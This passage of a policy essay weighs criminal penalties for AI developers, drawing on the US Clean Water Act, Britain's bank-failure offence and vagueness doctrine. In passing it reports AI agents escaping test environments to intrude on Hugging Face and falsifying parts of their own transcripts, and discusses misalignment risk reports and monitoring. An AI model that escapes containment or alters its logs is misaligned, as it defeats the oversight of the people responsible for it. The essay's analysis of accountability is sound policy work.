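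Trahan has since revised the bill. By 26 November she had published a summary but not the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it was not yet clear whether the revised bill would keep the prison clause.

The two newer proposals are stricter about safety but seem to rely on civil enforcement. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act and mentions no criminal penalties in any of them. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, promised "civil penalties for violations" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline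 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But summaries are weak evidence on this point because they can omit short provisions, and the prison clause in the July FRONTIER Act was a single sentence on page 70 of 74.

### How clearly a crime must be defined

American courts strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide whom to charge. Europe has a similar principle, which Meta invoked against Italy's requirement of "suitable" safety measures.

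The principle allows a criminal statute to set a general standard without listing every prohibited act. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law. Justice Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on whether they judged a matter of degree as a jury later would. Reckless driving is a crime everywhere in the United States, and no statute lists all the ways to drive recklessly. Courts are also more likely to accept loose wording if the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the conduct was wrong.

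A crime of "recklessly deploying an unsafe AI system" might therefore survive a constitutional challenge, but it would be a poor law on its own. Most jurors drive and know roughly what dangerous driving looks like, but very few have tried to contain an AI model, so they would have to choose between expert witnesses. A developer could not predict which expert they would believe.

Legislators can avoid much of this difficulty by letting a regulator list the required steps. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of shepherds who had grazed sheep in a forest reserve without the permit that the agriculture secretary's rules required. Congress had made it a crime to break those rules and set the punishment, but left the details of the rules to the secretary. An AI regulator with similar authority could update a list of safety steps as testing methods changed,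 and each change would apply only to later conduct.

### Which duties could support a criminal charge

Some candidates for such a list are more settled than others. The table ranks them by how easily a court could decide whether someone had broken each duty.

| Duty | How settled it is | Suitability for a criminal charge |
|---|---|---|
| Not making false safety statements | SB 53 prohibits them, and older laws punish many lies | Suitable now, if the lie is knowing |
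| Reporting a serious incident | The state and EU rules all require it but define incidents differently | Suitable now for knowing concealment of a listed incident |
| Running a promised evaluation | SB 53 requires it if the framework promises it | Suitable once a regulator sets a minimum |
| Sealing a test environment | Increasingly common since the 2026 intrusions, but not spelled out in law | Suitable once a regulator defines the checks |
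| Keeping monitoring switched on | Developers have monitors but have not always used them | Suitable once a regulator says which models need them |
| Releasing a model only if it is safe enough | Experts disagree about the evidence | Unsuitable, except where the person believed it was unsafe |

False statements come first because a court can judge them without a theory of AI safety, by comparing what the company said it did with what it did. Lying to a federal agency about a material matter is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Before selling shares to the public, a company files documents, as Anthropic recently has, and wilfully lying in them is also a crime.

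Two proposals would make particular executives responsible for the truth of safety statements. An early draft of the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the threat of perjury before the governor vetoed the bill. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for licensing AI companies would require similar certificates every quarter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A signature ties a statement to one person. But the certificate should list facts, because "we ran this test" is much easier to prove false than "we believe the risk is low".

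Incident reporting rules set clear deadlines but are less clear about which incidents must be reported. California and New York generally count a loss of control only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or injury, while a federal draft from June did not require harm, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would exclude incidents during "structured testing", so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion under it. A legislature could fix this by listing the events that must be reported, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to an outside computer, and punishing anyone who knowingly hides one.

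A company's promise to run an evaluation is also easy to check if it names the test and the model. But a weak test can satisfy the letter of the promise, so a criminal law can make a company run a test without ensuring that the test is informative. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic itself has warned that existing safety tests can be easy to manipulate and that small design choices can change the results.

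After its own intrusions, Anthropic also hardened its test environments, suspended many tests that gave models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to some of the tests that still needed that access. These steps suggest that sealing and monitoring are becoming normal practice. Making it a crime to omit them needs care, because under a duty to keep every model contained, a team would be convicted if its sandbox had a flaw that nobody knew about. It would be fairer to require developers to check the listed connections before starting a model with known hacking ability, and not to start it if an unapproved connection is open. The law could also forbid anyone to switch off a required monitor without recorded approval.

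### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Some of these precautions are not yet universal, so a defendant will argue that nobody else took them either. The best-known American answer to that argument comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals case about two tugs that lost coal barges in a storm off the east coast. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners didn't supply them.

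Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice usually shows what is reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new and available devices. A receiver was cheap and would probably have saved the barges, so the owners were negligent not to have one, even if other owners also went without.

The reasoning applies well to the monitors OpenAI owned but did not use in the Hugging Face case. If no other developer had monitored similar tests, that would not settle whether OpenAI had been careful.

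But *The T.J. Hooper* was a civil case that ended in damages. Imprisoning someone because a court decided afterwards that the whole industry had been careless would be much harsher. Common practice also has more weight under the criminal standard, since it is hard to call conduct a "gross deviation" from reasonable care when most competent people in the field do the same. Courts awarding damages can therefore follow Hand and decide after the event that a precaution was necessary, but a regulator should put the precaution on the list before anyone can be imprisoned for omitting it. Having a regulator set the list also stops developers from keeping basic practice low by all agreeing to do little, which is a risk whenever a profession sets its own standard.

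### The dispute over Anthropic's risk report

The decision to release a model, or to keep using it internally, is the hardest to turn into a criminal standard, as Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026* shows. The 186-page report covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. One is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

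METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

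If one of these models had then caused a disaster, the prosecution could have quoted METR's view that the evidence was inadequate, and the defence could have quoted its agreement that the risk was low. A jury could not fairly convict an executive for reaching a conclusion that a well-informed critic shared, even if the critic thought the reasoning was poor. But an executive who privately believed the risk was high and released the model anyway would be reckless on any view of the evidence.

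The same report contains facts that a court could handle more easily. According to the contents listed by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, one section covers an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A court can usually determine from system logs whether a monitor was running, without needing experts to agree on how dangerous the model was.

Similarly, the July FRONTIER Act would have had outside assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but would not have made it a crime to get that balance wrong.

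### Whether punishing broken promises rewards weak ones

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken SB 53, even though it ran more tests than a compliant developer that promised only two. The threat of prison would give company lawyers an even stronger reason to remove specific commitments from these frameworks.

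SB 53 gives a company a reason to keep extra precautions out of its enforceable framework, and there are already signs of this. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. He also objects that the latest version of Anthropic's main policy dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risks were under control. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly safety measures it had taken, including delaying a model. Both men may be right, since a company can be more careful than its framework requires.

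The objection is strong enough to rule out a crime based only on a company's own framework. A government minimum would avoid most of the problem, because a company could not reduce its exposure to prosecution by promising less. Breaking promises above the minimum would carry civil penalties at most, so engineers at a company that promised more would face no greater risk of prison than those at a company that promised only the minimum. The July FRONTIER Act would have required a regulator to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups also asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards.

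A developer that knowingly lies about following a framework could still be criminally liable at any level, since the public relies on the statement whether the framework is strong or weak.

The weakness of a fixed minimum is that people learn to satisfy the list and ignore the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* argued that people determined to game rules will always manage it, so companies also need a strong safety culture. The article responded to David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in protest, and who wanted the debate to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. Their argument is a good reason not to expect too much from a list enforced by criminal law, but it doesn't justify leaving the list unwritten, because a court can decide whether someone skipped a required check but has no fair way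 to convict a person for a poor culture.

No current rule could punish the engineer who signed for the unsealed test environment in any of the four versions, although California could seek up to $1 million from the employer for breaking the company's own framework. If a regulator had made the network check compulsory and a statute punished knowing breach, the engineer who knew the connection was open would be the easiest to convict. The one who suspected it was open could be convicted if the suspicion amounted to knowledge. The one who signed from habit would be guilty only if the statute also covered gross negligence, and the careful engineer would have complied by doing everything on the list.

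## The US Clean Water Act: negligent, knowing and endangering violations

The Clean Water Act, the main US law against water pollution, punishes industrial staff more heavily for the same breach the more they are at fault, and reformers would like the law to treat AI developers in much the same way. The maximum prison sentence is one year for negligence and 15 years for knowingly putting someone's life in danger. Congress separated the negligent and knowing offences in 1987, so prosecutors have used this scale for almost 40 years.

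### The offences and their penalties

The Act prohibits discharging pollutants into protected waters without a permit or in breach of one. Its criminal penalties are in 33 U.S.C. § 1319(c). Polluters also face civil penalties for each day of a breach, and the government does not have to prove fault to obtain them.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Fine for a first offence | Maximum prison term for a first offence |
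|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent violation | The person broke the rule through lack of care | $2,500 to $25,000 a day | 1 year |
| Knowing violation | The person knew what they were doing | $5,000 to $50,000 a day | 3 years |
| Knowing endangerment | The person also knew that the violation put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Up to $250,000, or $1 million for a company | 15 years |
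| False statements and tampering | The person knowingly lied in a required record or interfered with a monitoring device | Up to $10,000 | 2 years |

The maximum prison term doubles for a repeat offender. None of the offences requires an injury.

The Act has no separate level for recklessness. A manager who suspects that a valve is leaking and does nothing has committed a negligent violation, punishable by up to one year in prison, unless the suspicion was strong enough to count as knowledge.

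In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a "knowing" violation does not require knowing that the discharge breaks a permit. The government only had to prove that the defendants, two managers of a sewage plant, knew what they were discharging. Under an AI law with the same standard, an engineer who knew a monitor was off could be convicted even if they had never read the rule requiring it.

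Knowing endangerment is much harder to prove. The jury may consider only what the defendant actually knew or believed, not what a colleague knew. However, to prove knowledge, the statute lets prosecutors use evidence that the defendant "took affirmative steps to shield himself from relevant information", such as a manager telling staff to stop sending reports.

In 1990 a Massachusetts jury convicted John Borowski of knowingly endangering his factory workers, who suffered nosebleeds and headaches after pouring nickel solutions and nitric acid down the sinks. He was sentenced to 26 months in prison, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because the fumes had endangered the workers before the chemicals reached the public sewer. The federal hazardous waste law contains a similar offence. Allan Elias, who owned a fertiliser company in Idaho, received 17 years for that offence and related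 crimes after he sent workers without protective equipment into a tank that he knew contained cyanide waste. One of them suffered permanent brain damage.

### Hanousek and the ruptured pipeline

Edward Hanousek's crime was far less serious. He was the roadmaster of a railway in Alaska, responsible for its track and a project to quarry rock on an embankment 200 feet above the Skagway River. An oil pipeline ran beside the rails, at or near ground level. Before Hanousek took over the project in May 1994, the contractor had covered about 300 feet of the pipeline with railway sleepers, sand and gravel, as was customary. After he took over, nobody covered the rest of the pipeline along the 1,000-foot site, although the digger normally worked from a movable platform that protected the pipe below.

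Hanousek was off duty and at home on the evening of 1 October, when a digger operator employed by the contractor drove off the platform to clear fallen rocks from the track and hit the pipe. Between 1,000 and 5,000 gallons of heating oil ran into the river.

A jury convicted the supervisor of negligently discharging oil but acquitted him of conspiring to mislead the Coast Guard about the spill. He was the only person who went to prison, and his sentence was six months there, six months in a halfway house, six months of supervised release and a $5,000 fine. Prosecutors did not charge the operator below him. The jury also acquitted a more senior defendant, an officer of the railway and pipeline companies, of negligent discharge, though the officer later pleaded guilty to it and received probation.

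Hanousek appealed, arguing that the jury should have had to find a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, the *Model Penal Code*'s test for negligence. Judge David Thompson, writing for the Ninth Circuit in *United States of America v. Edward Hanousek, Jr* (1999), held that ordinary negligence was enough. The criminal provision says only "negligently", whereas Congress wrote "gross negligence" in the Act's civil penalty provisions, so it evidently could have required gross negligence here too. Oddly, a polluter can therefore go to prison for less fault than the higher civil penalty requires.

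The court also said that Hanousek could be guilty only of his own negligence, not the operator's. His failure was leaving the pipe uncovered while people used heavy machinery near it.

In January 2000 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented from that decision in *Hanousek v. United States* (2000). He objected to the Ninth Circuit's treatment of the Act as "public welfare" legislation, a class of laws on dangerous goods and activities for which courts relax the usual mental element. Hanousek's project had used standard equipment for ordinary work, and Thomas feared that the Ninth Circuit's ruling would expose "countless numbers of construction workers and contractors" to prosecution. He did not say whether punishing ordinary negligence was unconstitutional.

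The Tenth Circuit agreed with the Ninth in 2005, when it restored the conviction of David Ortiz. The trial judge had acquitted him because Ortiz did not know that the pollutant would end up in the Colorado River. Judge Lucero (2005) wrote that the Act covers any ordinary negligence that leads to a discharge.

### Managers with the power to prevent a violation

The Act's criminal provisions apply to "any responsible corporate officer". The idea comes from two Supreme Court cases on food and drugs. In the first, Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged drugs under its own label, and some of its shipments were adulterated or mislabelled. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him. Justice Felix Frankfurter upheld the conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). He accepted that the law could be hard on people who had not knowingly done wrong, but thought it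 fairer to put the risk on those who could inform themselves than on a helpless public. He declined to define which employees were responsible and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he believed guilt is personal, and he pointed out that nobody had claimed Dotterweich knew of the shipments.

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, where mostly the same people were responsible for hygiene. Park said he had delegated the problem to dependable subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), Chief Justice Warren Burger held that the prosecution needed to prove only that Park's position gave him the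 authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he had failed to do so. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

Courts interpret an officer's defence of powerlessness narrowly. One defendant argued that a farmer had driven mice into his warehouse by ploughing a nearby field, but the Ninth Circuit held in *United States of America v. Dean Starr* (1976) that he should have foreseen this. Penalties have also grown since Park's case. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although the government had not proved that they knew their eggs were contaminated.

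The responsible corporate officer doctrine is weaker for serious charges under the Clean Water Act. In *United States v. Iverson* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors who charge an officer with a knowing violation need not prove that he took part in the pollution if he had authority to stop it, but they must prove that he knew the facts himself.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine could have the greatest effect at the negligent level, where no knowledge is necessary. In *United States v. Hong* (2001), the defendant controlled a company but had carefully avoided taking a title. An appeals court still held that he was a responsible officer, and upheld a total of 36 months in prison for several negligent violations. That equals the maximum for one knowing violation, so a judge who adds sentences together can erase much of the difference between the levels. *Criminal Negligence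 Prosecutions Under the Federal Clean Water Act* (Solow and Sarachan, 2002) describes the fear that courts might convict managers merely for being managers, but points out that Hong had been present during discharges and had refused his employees' requests for filtering equipment.

If Congress extended this doctrine to AI, a company head who read a report about one escape and then left the same people and methods in place for other tests would be in much the same position as Park. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the executive knew about the next unsealed test. This would largely solve the problem of tracing a failure to an individual, but it would do so by requiring much less fault.

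### How prosecutors have used the Act

Prosecutors have rarely charged negligence alone. Solow and Sarachan, both former heads of the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, counted 86 negligence cases among 1,350 federal pollution prosecutions from 1987 to 1997, or about 6%. Their count through the end of 2000 was 117, an average of eight or nine a year nationwide. About two-thirds of these cases included at least one individual defendant, and guilty pleas fully resolved about 90% of them.

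Some of the cases involved extraordinary harm, like the Exxon Valdez oil spill. In others, serious harm followed what the two lawyers call gross negligence, though they describe it as disregarding a known risk, which is closer to recklessness. The remaining cases either combined negligence with more serious charges or ended in a plea bargain with negligence as the compromise. In 36 of the 53 cases that led to convictions for both negligent and knowing violations, the company was convicted of the knowing violation and the individual only of the negligent one. The level of a conviction therefore reflects bargaining as well as fault, and a count of "negligent" defendants probably includes some who acted knowingly.

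Later figures cover all levels of fault. *Illegal Discharge* (Ozymy and Jarrell, 2021) found 828 prosecutions under the Act between 1983 and 2019. *Prosecuting Individuals for Crimes Under the U.S. Clean Water Act*, a later study by the same researchers (Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy), examined 359 prosecutions of individuals since 1983, which produced a total of 241 years of prison and 909 years of probation. That averages about eight months of prison per case, although many defendants would have served none.

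Defendants can include senior executives. In 2014 a chemical leak from a Freedom Industries storage tank contaminated the tap water of about 300,000 people in West Virginia. The company's former president pleaded guilty to negligent discharge and related offences and went to prison for 30 days.

Uhlmann found in *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime Redux* that courts jailed a smaller share of environmental defendants than of defendants in other regulatory cases. Those convicted at trial were more than twice as likely to go to prison as those who pleaded guilty, and Hanousek and Hong both went to trial.

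Enforcement also depends on who is in government. E&E News' *Trump DOJ slow-walks environmental enforcement* reported Uhlmann's finding that Clean Water Act prosecutions fell 70% in the first two years of Donald Trump's first term. An administration that opposed an AI law could likewise bring very few cases under it.

### Whether carelessness should be a crime

The usual objection to punishing ordinary negligence is that everyone is careless sometimes. A driver who glances at the radio or a surgeon who miscounts swabs may owe damages, but few people would call them criminals. In *Questions of Intent*, Friedman and Hackney (1999) observed that few corporate managers would call full compliance with environmental rules truly feasible. If so, almost any manager could face a charge when something goes badly wrong.

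According to Uhlmann's *Prosecutorial Discretion and Environmental Crime* (2014), Congress made few distinctions between environmental violations that deserve prosecution and those that deserve a civil or administrative penalty, so prosecutors decide which to charge as crimes. Uhlmann proposed that they reserve criminal charges for cases with an aggravating factor, such as serious harm, deception or repeated violations. Most prosecutors may use this discretion sensibly, but defendants have no legal right to insist that they do.

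The public welfare argument for punishing negligence is that people who drink from a river cannot inspect the factory upstream, while its manager can usually prevent a leak by taking reasonable care. In *United States v. Balint* (1922), the Supreme Court said that punishing a negligent person may be necessary to "stimulate proper care". Defenders of the Act can add that the Court has allowed some public welfare offences with no mental element, so requiring negligence is comparatively lenient.

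This reply also depends on fair warning. Windham and Fletcher (2011) explain in *“Green Collar Criminals” and Wetlands Uncertainty* that courts relax the mental element because the defendant had notice that the dangerous activity was regulated. Hanousek did not deny knowing about the pipeline, and the Ninth Circuit thought this knowledge should have alerted him that strict rules were likely.

A frontier developer testing a model it knows can hack has at least as much warning as Hanousek had. But an accountant who gives an office AI agent the wrong permissions is more like Thomas's contractors, using a common tool for ordinary work. Any AI offence based on negligence should therefore apply only to people who handle the most dangerous models.

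Prison for ordinary negligence seems hard to justify even for them. Knowing that rules probably exist helps only if they can find out what the rules require, and most basic AI practice is still unwritten. Federal prosecutors have also mostly kept negligence charges for grave harm, worse conduct or plea bargains. A legislature could write some of that restraint into the law by requiring gross negligence. This would not give juries a precise line, because courts treat gross and simple negligence as differing only in degree, according to Bloomberg Law's *Simple Negligence and Clean Water Act Criminal Liability*. It would still protect someone whose only fault was a brief lapse of attention.

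### Limits, measurements and records

The Act is workable largely because permits set numerical limits, so prosecutors can often prove a breach without debating what is safe. A typical sewage plant, for example, may release no more than 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre of water, averaged over 30 days. The operator must take samples, maintain monitoring equipment and report the results, and inspectors may enter the site and copy the records. Lying in those records is also a crime, and false reporting accounted for 17% of the prosecutions that Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy studied.

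Measurements can establish that a breach occurred, but not whether somebody was careless. Anyone could see the oil in the Skagway River, but to decide whether Hanousek was at fault, the jury had to consider what a careful supervisor would have done. The best evidence of that was the local custom of covering the pipe.

In *San Francisco v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency must tell a permit holder what to do and cannot make it responsible for the final quality of the water. San Francisco's permit had prohibited discharges that contributed to poor water quality in the ocean, whatever the city did to prevent them. The decision interpreted only the Clean Water Act, but the same reasoning supports giving AI developers a list of required steps rather than imposing a general ban on unsafe models.

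Some of the conditions that make the Clean Water Act work also hold for frontier AI. Network logs can record an unauthorised connection from a test environment to an outside computer, which is the nearest equivalent of an oil spill. But nobody has set a limit on a model's hacking ability comparable to a discharge limit of 30 milligrams per litre, and a test score does not show how much harm the model will do.

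Developers also keep detailed records, but American regulators have no routine right to inspect them, as they do with a factory's. The records may be less reliable than a factory's too, because some AI agents can alter them. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified small parts of their own transcripts. An AI law would need to require logs that the model cannot change and penalize staff who tamper with them.

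If a law like the Clean Water Act covered AI tests, the engineer who knew that the environment was open would face up to three years for the breach and up to two for the false signature. The 15-year maximum would apply only if they also knew that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The engineer who suspected that the environment was open would face up to one year, or up to three if a jury treated the suspicion as knowledge. The engineer who signed out of habit could also face up to one year, even if the seal was one of 60 boxes to tick. The careful engineer would have committed no crime.

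## Britain's crime of recklessly causing a bank to fail

A senior manager of a British bank can go to prison for up to seven years for a reckless decision that makes the bank fail. Parliament created the offence in 2013 in response to the financial crisis of 2008, but official records showed no prosecutions by September 2024. The offence applies only to senior managers, unlike the US Clean Water Act, under which a railway supervisor has gone to prison. It is part of the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named people responsible for each part of a bank and lets regulators fine or ban them. Bankers are a useful comparison for AI executives because both can profit from risks whose worst consequences fall on the public.

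### Why Parliament wanted a new crime

The British government rescued several banks during the crisis, including RBS and HBOS. Its cash outlay peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 per person, according to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013). The Commission, a committee of members of both Houses, found that top bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said the bankers involved "got away with it", as quoted in Kingsley Napley's *Recklessness law will not stop bankers getting away with it* (2014).

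The Treasury had already asked the public about several possible crimes, ranging from strict liability to recklessness. According to HM Treasury's *The Government’s response to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013), a clear majority of those who commented opposed any criminal penalty, but those who discussed what form it should take generally preferred recklessness. The Commission recommended a crime of reckless misconduct. It expected convictions to be difficult but hoped that the risk of prison would give senior bankers "pause for thought". In IBTimes UK's *Banker Criminal Sanctions*, the Law Society, which represents solicitors, doubted that even the threat would change bankers' behaviour.

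### What the prosecution must prove

The offence is in section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. It has four parts:

- The defendant was a senior manager of a bank, building society or major investment firm, and took a decision about its business, agreed to it or failed to take available steps to stop it.
- The defendant was aware at the time of a risk that the decision might cause the institution to fail.
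- The defendant's conduct fell "far below what could reasonably be expected" of someone in that position.
- Carrying out the decision did cause the institution, or another one in the same group, to fail.

The second and third parts together come close to recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*. A manager who never noticed the danger is not guilty, however careless they were. The Act does not specify how large the risk must be, and almost any big banking decision carries some risk of disaster, so lawyers at a trial would mostly argue about whether the conduct fell far enough below the standard.

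As with other tests of gross fault, it would be hard to show that a banker's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected when the rest of the industry had been doing the same. *Criminalising Bank managers* (Black and Kershaw, 2013) raised this problem about negligence. When RBS bought much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007, after very limited checks, its board agreed unanimously and about 95% of the shareholders' votes were in favour. A prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that a decision with so much support fell far below that standard.

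Causation would also have been hard to prove, because a defendant responsible for one cause of RBS's failure could have blamed the others. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, identified six in its 2011 report: the takeover, weak capital, short-term borrowing, poor loans, trading losses and the wider crisis.

The offence also depends on luck. A manager who recklessly risks the bank's survival commits no crime under section 36 if the bank survives. The Commission had suggested that serious harm to customers might be enough for a prosecution, but Parliament required the institution to fail. An AI version of the offence would need to be based on a different kind of harm, since a frontier developer could cause a catastrophe and stay in business.

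### No prosecutions on record

Section 36 came into force on 7 March 2016 (Ellis Jones, *New criminal offence for senior management to be held responsible*, 2016), so it could not apply to the decisions that led to the crisis. On 23 September 2024 a justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, told Parliament that the ministry's court database had recorded no prosecutions for the offence since it took effect (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Institutions*, 2024).

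Few bank failures could have led to a prosecution. According to a UK government memorandum from about 2021, no bank or building society had entered insolvency since the end of 2014. In March 2023 the Bank of England used its emergency powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1, which probably counts as a failure under the Act. But the subsidiary got into trouble because its American parent collapsed, so it would have been a poor first case to prosecute.

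The lack of prosecutions and bank failures therefore doesn't show whether the offence works. Regulators also made banks hold more capital after 2008, which would have made failures rarer even without section 36. A commentary in the Law Gazette predicted few prosecutions, arguing that managers could avoid the offence by delegating authority. The Senior Managers Regime is supposed to prevent this.

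### Naming the responsible person

Under the Senior Managers Regime, which also began in March 2016, a bank must give regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. The Commission wanted managers to stay responsible even if they delegated the work or a committee took the decision. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The 2013 Act would have made managers prove they had taken such steps, but in 2016 Parliament put the burden of proof back on the regulators.

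The bank must also check every year that less senior employees who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Most staff must follow basic rules of conduct, such as acting with integrity and with due skill and care.

A 2023 case is closer to AI than most banking cases. TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks' financial safety, fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready to run the system, and had not made sure that TSB checked that assurance adequately. The PRA did not have to show that he intended harm or knew that the system would fail. An executive who accepts a team's word that a test environment is sealed, without asking how the team knows, makes a similar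 mistake.

Regulators have publicly penalised only a few people for failing in their duties as senior managers. Supporters argue that the regime works mostly by making managers more careful, and official evaluations offer some evidence for this. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reported that about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) drew on 58 consultation responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade bodies, and concluded that several of the legal requirements added paperwork without improving conduct.

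Both documents rely heavily on what regulated firms say about themselves. A bank has reason to tell its supervisor that the rules have improved its behaviour, and to tell the Treasury that they are a burden. Neither evaluation compared the risks managers took before and after 2016, or British banks with similar banks elsewhere.

The government and regulators now want to cut the regime's burden by 50% while keeping individual accountability. They plan to let some managers start work without prior approval and to remove the yearly fitness checks from legislation, though regulators could still require something similar. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the changes that need legislation are in a new financial services bill. Regulators have already made smaller changes, such as giving firms up to six months to report changes to managers' responsibilities, according to Chambers'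 *Financial services spotlight April SMCR reforms* (2026).

Six months would be too long for a frontier developer, because OpenAI's agents went from the first warning signs to the attack on Hugging Face in less than two months. But the basic idea suits AI well. If one OpenAI executive had been formally responsible for containing tests, a regulator could have asked that person why the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know about the message board when the on-call staff did. The executive would not automatically be guilty of anything.

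### The size and the chance of a penalty

Economists often describe deterrence by the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. Black and Kershaw list four conditions for an effective sanction: someone must detect the breach, the authorities must decide it is worth pursuing, the case must succeed, and the penalty must be meaningful. The first three determine the probability of punishment, and the fourth concerns its severity.

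All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a bank manager is considering a reckless decision that has a 1 in 100 chance of making the bank fail. If it fails, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the manager is prosecuted, and then a 2 in 5 chance of conviction, so the overall chance of prison is 1 in 1,000. Assume the manager would pay £1 million to avoid each year in prison. The table compares a seven-year sentence with a fine about the size of Abarca's, imposed for missing a required check whether or not anything goes wrong.

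| | Prison if the bank fails | Fine for the missed check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Severity | 7 years, valued at £7 million | £80,000 |
| Expected penalty | £7,000 | £16,000 |

The fine is the stronger deterrent in this example, although hardly anyone would choose prison over it. Even a 14-year sentence would raise the first figure only to £14,000.

The calculation leaves out disgrace, which executives may fear more than losing money. It also leaves out how people misjudge risk. Some worry about vivid dangers far more than the odds justify, while a confident manager may treat a 1 in 100 chance of failure as no chance at all. Finally, it leaves out what the executive stands to gain. If launching a product early would earn an executive £1 million, neither penalty in the table is nearly large enough to deter them, and a fine with a 1 in 5 chance of being imposed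 would have to exceed £5 million.

### Who really pays

A fine on a company may hardly affect the person who made the decision. If an executive owns 2% of a developer, a $1 million fine under California's SB 53 costs them about $20,000 in share value, or nothing if they have already left and sold their shares. The Commission thought British fines had often been "pitiful" compared with what banks gained from misconduct, and it wanted part of each fine to come out of staff pay.

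After regulators fined RBS for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the bank recovered £300 million from its bonus pool, including £112 million of bonuses it had awarded but not yet paid. Some of that money probably came from employees who had nothing to do with LIBOR. The advantage of deferring pay is that the company still holds the money when misconduct comes to light. The Commission wanted regulators to be able to defer bonuses for up to ten years. A similar rule could apply to AI executives' shares, which may be worth far more than any fine a court would impose.

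Damages deter too little when the harm could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and a $2 billion precaution looks like a waste of money to its shareholders. This is true even under strict civil liability. One of the better arguments for criminal penalties is that the threat of prison can still affect an executive when the company has nothing left to pay.

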